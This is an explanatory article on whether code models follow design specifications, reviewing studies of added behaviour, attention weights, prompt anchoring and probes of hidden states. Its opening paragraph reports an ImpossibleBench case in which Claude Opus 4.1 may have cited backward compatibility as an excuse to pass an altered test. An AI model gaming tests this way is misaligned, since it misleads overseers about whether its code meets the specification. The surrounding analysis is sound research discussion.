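The most familiar code for a task often includes things the specification didn't ask for. One task in *ImpossibleBench* was to change Django, a web framework, so that its MySQL connection would use the new names for two settings instead of the old ones. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that accepted both names for each setting and used the old one when both were present. It justified this as backward compatibility, a common convention, but the code contradicted the purpose of the change.

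The altered test also expected the old name to take priority. Zhong and colleagues couldn't determine whether Claude used the convention as an excuse to pass the test or misunderstood the task.

There is little evidence about how often models add behaviour without such pressure. E2EDevBench checks code against a list of requirements, so it can detect missing behaviour but not additions. Most functional tests have the same limitation. Sas and colleagues provide a rough indication from the libraries they had an agent rebuild. When the agent had the design documents, about three in ten of the modules it created outside the interface contract matched no module name in the original. Some of these were probably ordinary modules under different names.

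An addition isn't necessarily a mistake. No specification covers everything, and a competent programmer would add basic error handling to the booking service without being asked. But suppose the agent also makes the payments module retry every failed charge, a common convention that the design document neither requested nor forbade. If a charge goes through before the connection fails, the retry charges the customer twice.

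Comparison runs that give the model only a one-line request can show whether such additions come from convention. If retry code appears about as often as it does with the full document, the document probably didn't prompt it. That wouldn't prove that the model ignored the document, since the document left the decision open.

### Which failures are evidence of surface matching?

Editing the document can confirm surface matching only if the other likely causes stay constant. The edited and original versions should be the same length and be run with the same step limit and tests, and the change in the code should exceed the variation between repeated runs.

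| Failure | Is it evidence of surface matching? | Edit that would confirm it, and the expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted requirement | Weak, unless most of the omitted requirements are unusual | Replace an unusual requirement with a common one that takes as much work. The agent now implements it. |
| Misread requirement | Moderate if the error produces a familiar design, otherwise weak | Change the rule so that the familiar design becomes correct. The agent writes the same design as before. |
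| Rule applied in only some modules | Weak on its own | Reword the module descriptions so that different modules share words with the rule. Compliance moves with those words. |
| Distant passage missed | Strong if the text's length and the passage's position stay the same | Reword the passage to share words with the task. The agent now follows it. |
| Tests override the text | Very weak, because the model may have understood the text | No rewording would settle it. If the agent follows the text once the tests agree with it or are absent, priority is the likelier cause. |
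| Unrequested behaviour | Moderate if it also appears without the document, otherwise weak | Add a clear rule against the behaviour. The agent still includes it. |

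## What do attention weights show about the parts of a specification a model uses?

Attention weights set how much each new token draws on every earlier one, but even a large weight on a rule in the design document wouldn't show that the rule affected the code. For example, a payments module might use a database command that another section of the document forbids. The code alone doesn't show whether the model drew on that rule. If the model's weights are public, a researcher could measure how much attention the rule received when the model wrote the command.

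### How a head sets its weights

Each attention head converts every token's hidden state into three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. The head compares the current token's query with the key of every token up to that point, and a closer match gives a larger weight. It then mixes the values in proportion to the weights:

```
weight(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ exp(q_i · k_m / √d)    (sum over m = 1 to i)
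output(i)    = Σ weight(i, j) × v_j                           (sum over j = 1 to i)

q, k, v = query, key and value
d       = how many numbers the query contains
```

Suppose three tokens have match scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the division by √d. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights always add up to 1.

A token with a large attention weight can still add almost nothing to a head's output, because the head multiplies the weight by the token's value vector, which may be close to zero. It is also hard to tell from the weights which words' information a head uses. In later layers, a token's hidden state contains information from other tokens, so a head that attends only to "database" could still pick up a rule about the database stated elsewhere in the specification.

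### From thousands of weights to one score per passage

The 15-billion-parameter version of StarCoder2, an open coding model, has 40 layers with 48 heads each. To choose the next token after a 400-token text, it computes 768,000 attention weights. A researcher who wants one score for the database rule has to combine these weights across heads, layers and generated tokens, and each choice about how to combine them can change the result.

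*Follow-up Attention* (Paltenghi, Pandita and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways to combine attention weights across heads and layers, the mean and the maximum. Suppose one head in a layer of 48 heads gives a rule in the specification a weight of 0.30 and the others give it none. The mean is about 0.006, which looks negligible, while the maximum is 0.30. Taking the maximum reveals a single specialised head, but it also picks up any head that produces a large weight for an unrelated reason.

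Summing attention weights over all steps favours early text, because more tokens come after it and can attend to it. Paltenghi and colleagues therefore average the weight on each token over only the tokens that could attend to it. They also tested rollout, an existing method that estimates how much information from each token reaches the final layer by multiplying attention weights along paths through the layers.

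*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (Katzy, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that a small number of tokens receive most of the weight in any given head. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks, and the first token of a text is a common one. Sinks probably form because a head's weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. A sink with a small value vector has little effect on the output, but its large weight distorts any comparison of raw weights.

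The table shows an invented example for the booking service, with the weights averaged over all heads at one step. The last column is each region's share of the weight divided by its share of the tokens, both excluding the opening token. A score of 1 means that a region received weight in proportion to its length.

| Region (invented numbers) | Tokens | Share of weight | Score corrected for length |
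|---|---|---|---|
| Opening token | 1 | 40% | Left out |
| Orders section | 120 | 12% | 0.7 |
| Payments section | 80 | 12% | 1.0 |
| Notices section | 60 | 3% | 0.3 |
| Database rule | 8 | 3% | 2.5 |
| Code written so far | 131 | 30% | 1.5 |

The raw shares make the rule look as unimportant as the notices section, but the rule received more weight per token than any other region. Researchers who publish attention shares therefore need to state how they combined the weights. Akli and colleagues, for instance, used only the last layer and the last token for the shares they reported for descriptions and worked examples.

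### Do models attend to the words programmers mark as important?

Kou, Chen and colleagues (2024) did the founding study of attention to task descriptions in code generation, *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers*. They reasoned that a model that understands a task should rely on the same words as a programmer, while one that has learned superficial patterns might rely on trivial words.

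Two experienced Python programmers marked the words they considered essential in 1,138 task descriptions from HumanEval and MBPP. They marked conditions, operations, data types and properties such as "first" or "all". The descriptions averaged 29.6 words, of which the programmers marked an average of 7. A third programmer independently marked the HumanEval tasks and agreed reasonably well with the first two.

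Kou and colleagues then used twelve methods to score how important each word was to six models. Six methods added up attention weights from the first layer, the last layer or all layers, either while the model read the description or while it wrote the code. Four used gradients, which estimate how much the output would change if a token's numerical representation changed slightly. The last two changed the description and observed the effect on the output. SHAP deletes words in various combinations. BERT masking replaces one word at a time with a guess from BERT, a smaller language model that fills in gaps, and measures how much the code changes.

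This table gives the F1 score between each model's five highest-scoring words and the programmers' words. The attention and gradient columns cover scores from when the model was writing code.

| Model | pass@1 | Attention, first layer | Attention, last layer | Gradient (saliency) | Deleted words (SHAP) | Replaced words (BERT masking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67% | – | – | – | 31.7% | 30.0% |
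| CodeGen | 24% | 9.0% | 27.3% | 40.5% | 30.0% | 47.1% |
| InCoder | 15% | 41.4% | 37.5% | 35.0% | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| GPT-J | 12% | 6.7% | 12.0% | 35.0% | 30.3% | 45.2% |
| PolyCoder | 6% | 38.1% | 28.9% | 32.4% | 31.4% | 45.0% |
| CodeParrot | 4% | 39.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 30.2% | 46.9% |

Kou and colleagues conclude that models consistently attend to different words from programmers. Agreement was mostly low, but it depended heavily on the method used to measure it. On the same tasks, CodeGen scores 9.0% with first-layer attention and 47.1% with BERT masking. Some of the attention scores are lower than random choice would give. About 24% of the words in an average description were important, but fewer than 10% of CodeGen's top five words in the first layer were. Attention sinks on punctuation or opening words could explain this, though Kou and colleagues don't test that.

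Agreement with programmers about which words matter is a poor measure of a model's understanding. In Kou and colleagues' study, GPT-4 solved far more tasks than any other model but agreed least with the programmers under BERT masking, the main method. CodeParrot solved fewer than 4% of the tasks but agreed with the programmers about as well as any model. It also had the highest agreement in the study, measured using the ten words that received the most attention in its last layer.

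They suggest that GPT-4 may reason differently from people, but there are simpler possible explanations. A strong model may work out a replaced word from the rest of the description and write the same code, which would make an important word look unimportant. Any variation between repeated runs would also add noise to every word's score. With SHAP, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more than the other models, though all six were within two points of each other.

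The researchers also examined 211 incorrect solutions by CodeGen and GPT-4, using BERT masking. They linked 57 of them, or 27%, to five patterns:

| Pattern | Example from CodeGen | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a condition | Asked to match "a" followed by zero or more "b"s, it required at least one "b". | 6 |
| Missed a descriptive word | Asked for the nth power of individual elements in a list, it raised only one element to that power. | 13 |
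| Missed an operation | Asked to count matching pairs in two lists, it checked whether the lists were equal. | 6 |
| Missed a data type | Asked to match a word with "z" inside it, it never looked for "z". | 7 |
| Attended to the right word but misunderstood it | Asked for the nth Bell number, it calculated a factorial. | 25 |

The most common pattern isn't a failure of attention, since "bell" was among the highest-scoring words. Only the other 32 solutions, about 15% of the sample, involve a word the model seems to have missed. Even in those, it's uncertain whether the missed word led to the error, because the researchers looked only at incorrect code. With agreement this low, many correct solutions probably also have important words outside the highest-scoring group. Checking how often that happens would show whether missing a word makes an error more likely.

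A model's attention can also resemble human attention through quite shallow processing. Paltenghi and colleagues tracked the eyes of 25 developers who answered questions about code, and used a model's attention to predict which line a developer would look at next. Their best method compares the tokens that attend to one word in one layer with the tokens that attend to another word in the next layer. Its top three lines overlapped with the developers' choices by 47%, against 42.3% for predictions based on another developer's session. But it worked well even with only the earliest layers, and the researchers suggest that the words' initial representations may be almost enough. A simple baseline that predicted developers would stay near the current line also worked better than one that predicted they would move to other lines with the same word.

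### Can attention explain what a model writes?

Researchers debated whether attention weights explain a model's predictions before anyone applied the question to code generation. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, different weights should lead to a different prediction. The paper studied recurrent networks, an older kind of model that reads text one word at a time.

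Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with gradients and with a leave-one-out test. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) explains that this test removes one word and uses the resulting change in the output as the measure of that word's importance. Gradients and leave-one-out agreed well with each other, but attention had no consistent correlation with either. They then shuffled the weights, and also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the prediction almost unchanged. They found many such alternatives, so a chart of the original weights would be only one of several conflicting explanations for the same result.

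Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace's search for alternative attention weights treated the weights as independent of the model. The search detached the attention scores from the parameters that compute them and found new weights for each input separately. A real model computes its weights with the same parameters for every input, so alternative weights that work for one sentence may not be weights that any trained model would produce. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), the alternative weights also performed less reliably than the learned ones.

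The objection weakens the case against attention but does not show that attention explains anything. The same survey concludes that attention weights may plausibly explain why a model focused on some part of the input, but do not prove that this part mattered.

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, make a stronger claim about transformers, the kind of model that now writes code. They argue that the formal arguments against using attention as an explanation are wrong, and they calculate an "efficient attention" that keeps only the components of the weights that can affect the output. They report that, on tasks that depend on context, these components are necessary and sufficient to predict the model's output. This could solve the problem of large weights on tokens that contribute nothing. It wouldn't show whether a model used the relation in "Only orders writes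 to the database" or just the words "orders" and "database", because the sentence would affect the output in either case.

Gradients cover the whole model, including the computations between attention layers, but calculating them requires the model's weights. They also measure the effect of a tiny change in the numbers that represent a word. Replacing "orders" with "payments" in a design document is a much larger change, so a gradient may not predict its effect.

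Deleting or replacing words tests a real change to the input and works on closed models. It is slower, because the model has to run again for each change, and the edited text may be ungrammatical or mean something else. If BERT replaces "orders" in the database rule with "admin", the edit changes who has permission to write. Each replacement makes a small change to the rule that the researcher didn't choose, so a deliberate edit will show more about how a model responds to the rule.

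The choice between deletion and replacement matters too. Kou and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For the top five words, averaged over the five open models, BERT masking scored 0.27, the gradient methods about 0.21, SHAP 0.11 and the attention methods at most 0.12. (The paper says that BERT masking also had the highest alpha for the top ten words, but its own table gives 0.26 for BERT masking and up to 0.31 for gradients.)

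People's preferences don't show which method is right. Kou and colleagues showed 22 students the highlighted words for eight tasks, and the students rated SHAP as closest to their own attention. But across all the tasks, SHAP agreed less with the programmers' words than the gradient method in the same comparison did. An explanation can also look sensible without describing how the model produced the code.

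### Amplifying the prompt

If models neglect parts of a specification, making those parts more influential should improve the code. Tian and Zhang (2025) tried this in *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation*. They first found that, in five coding models, the share of last-layer attention on the prompt fell as the code grew longer. Gradients showed a similar decline.

Some decline in attention to the prompt is inevitable, because the code makes up a growing share of the text. A model that weighted every token equally would put all its attention on a 200-token prompt at the start, half after writing 200 tokens, and a third after writing 400. Only a faster decline would suggest neglect. Tian and Zhang also found that incorrect programs were about 60% longer on average than correct ones, and longer at each level of difficulty. But a model may write more code just because it can't solve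 the problem.

Their method, Selective Prompt Anchoring, doesn't change any attention weights. It changes the logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. At each step, the method works as follows:

1. Run the model on the full prompt and the code so far.
2. Run it again with the chosen text masked by a token that carries almost no meaning.
3. Subtract the second set of logits from the first to estimate what the chosen text contributed.
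4. Multiply that difference by a strength ω and add it to the masked logits.

```
new logits = masked logits + ω × (full logits − masked logits)
```

A strength of 1 gives the original output, and a larger value increases the influence of the chosen text. Tian and Zhang found that 1.25 improved results in all their settings. Suppose the booking model is writing payments code and has to record a charge. It can hand the record to the orders module or write it to the database itself, and the experimenter anchors the database rule:

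| Next token (invented logits) | Full document | Rule masked | Strength 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `orders` | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.30 |
| `db` | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.15 |

Without anchoring, the model chooses `db` and breaks the rule. With anchoring, it chooses `orders`.

Tian and Zhang tested the method on six open models with 350 million to 33 billion parameters. The largest gain was 12.9 points of pass@1 on HumanEval, where a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model rose from 75.6% to 88.5%. But in these main results, they used the method only when the model's first solution had failed a test, so it could repair failures but not break correct solutions. This gave it an advantage over the baseline, which got only one attempt. When they applied the method to every task, the same model gained 7.6 points, and the average HumanEval gain across the six models fell from about 7.4 points to 4.7.

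The remaining 4.7 points are still good evidence that the prompt often influences these models less than it should. The results by prompt length are less clear because they don't fit the main results. The researchers report gains of 1.1 points on the shortest third of HumanEval's prompts and 11.7 on the longest, which would be encouraging for long design documents. But for the 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the gains in the three equal groups imply an overall gain of 12.9 points, while the paper reports 3.1 when the method runs on every task.

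The most relevant experiment anchored (gave extra influence to) only the words that the programmers in Kou and colleagues' study had marked as important. HumanEval scores rose by 3.7 points on average, compared with 5.5 when the method anchored the whole description. To explain the difference, Tian and Zhang suggest that a model needs different words at different steps, or that separators and other apparently empty tokens help it follow the text.

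Anchoring amplifies whatever the text contributed, so a gain from it doesn't show that a model uses a document's structure. In the example above, the model might have favoured `orders` because it understood who may write to the database, or just because the word appears in the rule. If the rule were "Orders never writes to the database", a model that matched words would favour `orders` just as much, and anchoring would make the mistake more likely.

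Editing the rule could separate these explanations. The experimenter would anchor "Only payments writes to the database" and check whether the sensitivity score rises, then repeat the test with a control sentence that has similar words but no bearing on permissions, such as "Payments appears in the database manual." If the score rose only with the rule, that would suggest that anchoring strengthened a relation the model had already extracted from it. If both sentences had the same effect, the words alone would be enough to explain it.

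### Searching every head for patterns

Combining all the heads into one score may hide the few that matter. Katzy and colleagues instead recorded each head's attention weights in three StarCoder2 models as images, and trained a vision model to recognise recurring shapes in them. The images contained diagonal lines, where tokens attend to others at a regular distance; vertical stripes, where many tokens attend to the same one; and squares of various sizes. Few of these shapes appeared when the input was random tokens.

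The researchers then tried to predict from these shapes whether StarCoder2 would correctly fill a gap in a Java file. StarCoder2 filled the gap correctly in half the examples, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Predictions were about 55 to 60% accurate for names of variables and functions, and reached about 70% for the ends of lines. The heads that helped predict success varied with the task.

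To find out what these heads contribute, Katzy and colleagues switched some of them off. They tested the model on 1,000 gaps that it had filled correctly and 1,000 that it had not. In the best case, switching off a small number of heads produced a net gain of 271 correct answers, or 13.6% of the sample. When several hundred were switched off, the model eventually filled all 2,000 gaps incorrectly.

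Removing a few heads improved accuracy, whether their patterns were associated with errors or, surprisingly, with correct answers. A head's pattern can therefore be associated with correct answers even if the model doesn't need that head to produce them. The researchers suspect that several groups of heads compete to produce the answer and that removing a few settles the competition. The gain also depends on the sample, since a task the model usually gets right would have fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to lose.

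These inputs were 256-token pieces of Java, not specifications, so the results don't show how a model reads a design document. The approach could still help find attention heads worth testing. Katzy and colleagues present it as a way to locate interesting parts of a model, which researchers would then have to explain using other methods.

### A test for the booking service

With the booking service, we can test more specifically whether a model writing payments code draws on the database rule in another section more than shared words and position would predict.

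The experimenter gives the model the design document and an unfinished payments module that stops just before the line that records a charge. The model must then either write to the database or pass the record to orders. The unfinished code is the same each time because a model that has already written `db` will probably draw more on any passage about databases.

Each document contains the rule and a decoy with the same important words: "The database team writes only to orders about outages." The decoy is about messages between people and doesn't affect which module may save a charge. The rule comes first in half of the documents, and the decoy comes first in the rest. Averaging the attention weights over both orders removes the effect of position, and dividing by the number of tokens in each sentence corrects for length.

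Renaming the modules to amber, birch and cedar removes familiar associations, such as the one between orders and saved records. The specification and the unfinished code still share words, though, because the experimenter has to use the new names in both. A further version therefore rewords the rule as "Amber alone may alter stored records" and leaves the decoy unchanged, so the decoy now shares more words with the code than the rule does.

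The table shows invented results for two models. A score of 1 is the average attention per token across the document.

| Version of the document (invented scores) | Model that uses the rule: rule | Model that uses the rule: decoy | Word-matcher: rule | Word-matcher: decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Modules renamed | 2.4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Modules renamed and rule reworded | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.2 |

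The model might also attend to the rule everywhere, perhaps because the rule contains a strong word like "only". The experimenter can check this by repeating the measurement elsewhere in the payments code, such as at the line that calculates a card fee. The rule is irrelevant there, so the extra attention it gets compared with the decoy should shrink or disappear.

Averaging over all attention heads could hide the effect, but testing each one separately makes false positives likely. In a model with 1,920 heads, about 96 would pass a test at the usual 5% significance level by chance even if none showed the effect. The experimenter should choose promising heads using one half of the documents and measure them on the other half.

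A positive result would show that the model finds the rule when it matters, even without shared words. The model could still misapply the rule, as in the Bell number example. The experimenter should let the model finish the line, then compare attention to the rule between runs that follow it and runs that break it. If attention is equal in both, the runs that break the rule probably fail at a stage after the model finds it.

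A negative result is harder to interpret because the model may have already stored the rule's meaning in the hidden states of later tokens, perhaps those that describe the payments module. Placing the rule and the decoy at the end of the document, after all the module descriptions, would leave fewer tokens where this could happen, but the model could still store the meaning in the tokens of the unfinished code that follows.

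## Can a document's structure be read from the model's hidden states?

A model may combine the database rule with its information about the payments module before it starts writing payments code. A probe, or small classifier, can test for this by using only a hidden state to try to predict something the document states, such as whether the payments module is allowed to write to the database.

If the probe works on documents it wasn't trained on, a simple calculation can extract information about a document's structure from the hidden state. The model may still not use that information when it writes code.

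### How a linear probe learns

To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on many documents for which the right answer is known, and saves the hidden state of a chosen token at a chosen layer. The model itself doesn't change. For a yes-or-no property, the probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability:

```
score              = w · h + b
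probability of yes = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))

h = hidden state,  w = the probe's weights,  b = a constant
```

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, 0.5 and −1.0, the weights are 2 and −1, and the constant is −0.5. The score is 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the probability of "yes" is 0.82.

Training adjusts the weights and the constant until the right answers get high probabilities. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, do this by minimising the following total over their training examples:

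```
Σ log(1 + exp(−y × score)) + λ‖w‖²

y = 1 if the right answer is yes, −1 if it is no
λ = how strongly to discourage large weights
```

A confident wrong answer adds far more to the sum than a confident right one, which adds almost nothing. Researchers usually train a separate probe for each layer, choose the best layer on one set of examples and report its accuracy on another. The separate test matters because a hidden state contains thousands of numbers, so a linear probe trained on only 1,600 examples, as in Choo and colleagues' work, can fit almost any labels, including random ones.

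### Distances that match a tree

A yes-or-no probe reads a single property, but a document's structure consists of relations between its parts. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, introduced a way to test for a whole tree of relations at once. The distance between two items in a tree is the number of links on the path between them. The structural probe learns a matrix B that transforms the hidden states so that the squared distances between them match the distances in the tree:

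```
‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² ≈ number of links between items i and j
```

The headings and sentences of the booking document form a small tree. After the transformation, its items could have these positions:

```
Whole document                     (0, 0, 0, 0)
Orders section                     (1, 0, 0, 0)
Payments section                   (0, 1, 0, 0)
"accepts a booking" (in orders)    (1, 0, 1, 0)
"charges the card" (in payments)   (0, 1, 0, 1)
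```

The two sentences differ by 1 in each of the four numbers, so their squared distance is 4. The path between them also has four links, because it goes from one sentence up to the orders section, up to the whole document, down to the payments section, and down to the other sentence. If a probe predicts all these distances correctly on new documents, a researcher can rebuild the tree by joining the items that are one link apart.

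That tree describes the document's layout, which may not match its rules. If "Only orders writes to the database" appears in the payments section, the rule is closest to payments in the tree but gives permission to orders. Dependencies can also form a loop, as when orders calls payments to charge a card and payments sends the result back by calling orders, and a tree can't contain a loop. Researchers therefore need separate probes for permissions and dependencies as well as a structural probe for headings.

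### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can score well by memorising its training examples. Suppose most of the training documents allow a component called "orders" to write to the database. The probe could learn to answer "yes" whenever it detects the word "orders", even if the model never connected that word with the rule.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check on probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. In a control task, each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. The model can't have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

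In this invented example, two probes predict whether a module may write to the database. The control task gives each module name a random "yes" or "no".

| Probe (invented numbers) | Real permissions | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large neural network | 97% | 90% | 7 points |
| Linear probe | 92% | 58% | 34 points |

The neural network is more accurate on the real task, but its 97% is weak evidence about the language model because the network is so good at memorising names. The linear probe's 92% is more convincing. Low selectivity shows that the network could have memorised the names, but doesn't prove that it did.

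### Syntax trees in older code models

Early probing work on code looked for the syntax tree, which shows how the pieces of a program fit together. In *What Do They Capture?*, Wan, Zhao and colleagues (2022) applied a structural probe to CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, two early code models. They report that every layer preserved the code's syntax structure.

Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024) examined models with 110 million to 3.7 billion parameters in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*. The models encoded relations among names, such as those of variables and functions, and relations among keywords and symbols, but not relations between the two groups. For example, `if` and `var1` are two links apart in the syntax tree for `if var1:` but three apart in the tree for `if var1 == var2:`, and the hidden states didn't reliably reflect such subtle differences. Larger models encoded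 less of the syntax than smaller ones.

Anand and colleagues also tested whether hidden states with different labels formed separate clusters. They did this without training a classifier or assuming that a linear calculation could extract the information.

Both studies used models that are old and small by current standards, so their findings may not apply to current ones. But their disagreement is a reason to be careful with averages, because a probe can do well over all pairs of tokens and still fail on one kind of relation. A probe for design documents should therefore have separate scores for ownership, dependencies and permissions.

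### Can a probe recover a document's headings?

The closest evidence on documents comes from Buchmann, Eichler and colleagues (2024), in *Document Structure in Long-Document Transformers*. They used 2,499 research papers to probe two models, LED and LongT5, looking at the part of each model that reads the input. The models received the text of each paper without its original formatting. The study then tested whether the probes could recover facts about the paper's hierarchy, such as whether a passage belonged under a particular heading.

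Buchmann and colleagues included two controls. In one, the model read each passage alone, without the rest of the paper. In the other, they replaced all the model's learned weights with random ones, except for the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the input before any layer processes it. These are the results for LED:

| What the probe predicts | Full paper | Passages alone | Random weights |
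|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a passage is a section heading, subsection heading or paragraph | 94.0% | 92.8% | 88.2% |
| Whether one passage is the parent of another | 85.7% | 84.8% | 82.9% |
| A passage's position among those with the same parent | 86.1% | 65.5% | 56.4% |
| Whether two passages have the same parent | 64.9% | 60.3% | 58.4% |

The probe scored 85.7% on parents, where guessing would be right about half the time, but access to the rest of the paper accounted for less than one point of that score. The probe probably relied on one passage reading like a heading and the other like a paragraph. Position is better evidence that the model represents the paper's organisation, because accuracy fell by 20 points when the model processed passages without the surrounding text.

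The low score for identifying passages with the same parent surprised Buchmann and colleagues, because knowing each passage's parent should be enough to tell. They suggest that combining the two pieces of information is difficult. The probe's design could explain why. It concatenates the two hidden states and applies a single linear layer, so its output is the sum of one number that depends only on the first passage and another that depends only on the second, and such a sum can't in general show whether the two parents match.

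To see why, take two passages from the orders section, O1 and O2, and two from the payments section, P1 and P2. The probe should give a positive score to passages from the same section and a negative score to passages from different sections:

```
Same section:        f(O1) + g(O2) > 0     f(P1) + g(P2) > 0
Different sections:  f(O1) + g(P2) < 0     f(P1) + g(O2) < 0
```

The two scores in the first row add up to f(O1) + f(P1) + g(O2) + g(P2), which must be positive. The two in the second row add up to the same total, which must be negative. The probe therefore can't get all four right, even if every hidden state records its passage's section. A structural probe avoids this problem because it measures the distance between the two states.

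Buchmann and colleagues also added markers for the type and depth of each passage and trained the models further with them. This raised scores by up to 6.8 F1 points on tasks such as answering questions about papers, which suggests the models had not recovered all the useful structure from plain text.

These results don't transfer directly to models that write code. The probed parts of LED and LongT5 can use text on both sides of a passage. A model that generates code usually reads from left to right, so its hidden state for the heading "Payments" can't draw on the paragraphs that follow.

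### What does a request require?

Choo and colleagues looked for something closer to a specification's requirements, in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They labelled each user request by whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes anything outside the conversation. All three labels are "no" for "Which chemical element has the symbol Fe?" The probes read the hidden state of the last prompt token, before the model began its answer.

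The researchers compared the probes with classifiers that used only the text, either by counting words and word fragments or by using a separate model's numerical representation of the sentence. They also asked the models to classify the requests themselves, given the definitions and four examples. The table shows how often each method was correct on all three questions, with ranges across the four models or the three text classifiers.

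| Method | Ordinary requests | Misleading wording |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 92.5–94.8% | 58.2–62.3% |
| Text classifiers | 83.3–86.0% | 35.9–38.6% |
| Asking the model | 54–69% | – |

On ordinary requests, the text classifiers did nearly as well as the probes, so the misleading requests are a better test. One mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests that the model must look up live data, but the request already includes the number needed. The probes beat the best text classifier by 20 to 24 points on these requests, so the hidden states contained more than the surface cues those classifiers used. The probes' accuracy also fell by more than 30 points, which suggests they still relied partly on wording.

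Choo and colleagues call the gap between the probes and the models' own answers "structured but silent". But the comparison favours the probes, which learned from 1,600 labelled requests, while the models had four examples and some unusual definitions to apply. For instance, "find a hotel" counts as changing nothing even if the user intends to book one. The researchers also didn't test whether the models used the information the probes detected when choosing tools, so the gap may reflect the classification task more than how the models act.

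### Information that is readable before the model can use it

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, compared what a probe can read with what a model's later layers can use. Their main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, had to predict the single-digit results of short Python programs.

The researchers first tested whether a linear probe could identify the correct digit from the hidden state at each layer. They then copied each hidden state into a prompt that contained the question but not the program, and let the remaining layers finish the calculation. If the model produced the correct digit, its later layers could use the information in that state.

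On average, the answer became usable 10.7 layers after the probe could first read it, or about 38% of the model's 28 layers. Across the 16 models tested, this average gap ranged from 24% to 42% of the layers.

The size of this gap depends partly on how Chen and colleagues measured it. They counted an answer as usable only when both tests succeeded at the same layer, so the gap could never be negative. The probe succeeded first, or at the same layer, in 74.2% of cases. Lucky guesses in the early layers could also make an answer seem readable too soon, but the main findings held when the researchers required correct answers at two or three consecutive layers.

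A probe that looks only for the answer can miss most of what goes wrong in harder programs. When the depth of function calls increased from one to three, the probe still found the answer at about the same layer. But the share of programs where the answer became usable fell from about 79% to 40%, and the share where it also survived to the final output fell from 61.1% to 2.5%.

For some programs, the answer could be read from the early hidden states, but the later layers didn't settle on any digit. Moving the early hidden state into the last few layers produced the right answer in 22 to 38% of these cases, depending on the task.

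A similar delay could affect design documents. A probe might find in a middle layer the rule that payments must not write to the database, but the later layers might be unable to use it to predict the next token. Chen and colleagues' results are a reason to test for this failure, but their programs are much simpler than a design document, so the results don't show how common it is.

### A frozen model that knew more than its answers showed

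Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct records of controlled experiments, each about 700 tokens long, that described actions and their effects. They then asked a yes-or-no question about which variable an action changed directly or how long the effect took. They didn't train the model further, and they used neutral names in a new random order each time so that a familiar name couldn't reveal the answer.

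The probes were trained on 12 families of experiments and tested on six others. They were compared with the model's own preference for "Yes" or "No" and with a classifier that saw only the words of the question. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on "yes" and "no" cases, so guessing would score about 0.5.

| Method | Original mechanisms | Names changed | Delays changed |
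|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last layer | 0.958 | 0.847 | 0.583 |
| The model's own answer | 0.653 | 0.583 | 0.417 |
| Question words only | 0.736 | 0.611 | 0.000 |

The gap between 0.958 and 0.653 is good evidence that the model did not use all the information in its hidden states. A language model calculates its scores for "Yes" and "No" from the last hidden state, and this calculation is also essentially linear. The probe and the model therefore used almost the same numbers but weighted them differently, and the probe's weights worked much better. Some of the probe's advantage may come from patterns in the questions, since the question words alone scored 0.736, but the probe still scored 22 points higher than that.

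The model also did badly when it had to choose its own experiments over 100 steps. With a prompt about cause and effect, the effects recorded from its proposed actions had an F1 of 0.163 against the true ones. Adding a filter that accepted only effects supported by the evidence raised the F1 to between 0.678 and 0.727. The poor results don't show that the model ignored the information the probe had found, because that information came from complete records in a different task, while here the model had to collect the evidence itself.

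The last column of the table is the most relevant to design documents, because changing a delay is like editing a rule. The classifier that saw only the question got every changed case wrong, which means the usual answer was no longer correct. The probe scored 0.583. It had apparently learned a pattern that worked for the original mechanisms but largely failed when the facts changed. A probe for design documents could fail in the same way if its training documents all followed similar designs.

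### A probe for the booking service

A probe for the booking service should test two relations: which module owns a responsibility and which rule governs a piece of code. The experimenter would generate many documents with randomly chosen module names, responsibilities and permissions, so that no name predicts a permission.

The experimenter would label pairs rather than use module names as labels, because a probe trained to output "orders" or "payments" can't output "amber". An ownership pair combines a responsibility with a module, such as "charges the card" and birch, and is labeled by whether the two belong together. A rule pair combines a rule with a point in unfinished code and is labeled by whether the rule applies there. The probe should compare the two hidden states, as a structural probe does, because a linear layer that adds separate scores for each state can't test whether they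 match.

The hidden states also have to come from tokens after the rule, so the experimenter could repeat all the module names at the end of the document and read the hidden states there. For rules, the right place is the end of the unfinished code, just before the model writes the code that saves a record.

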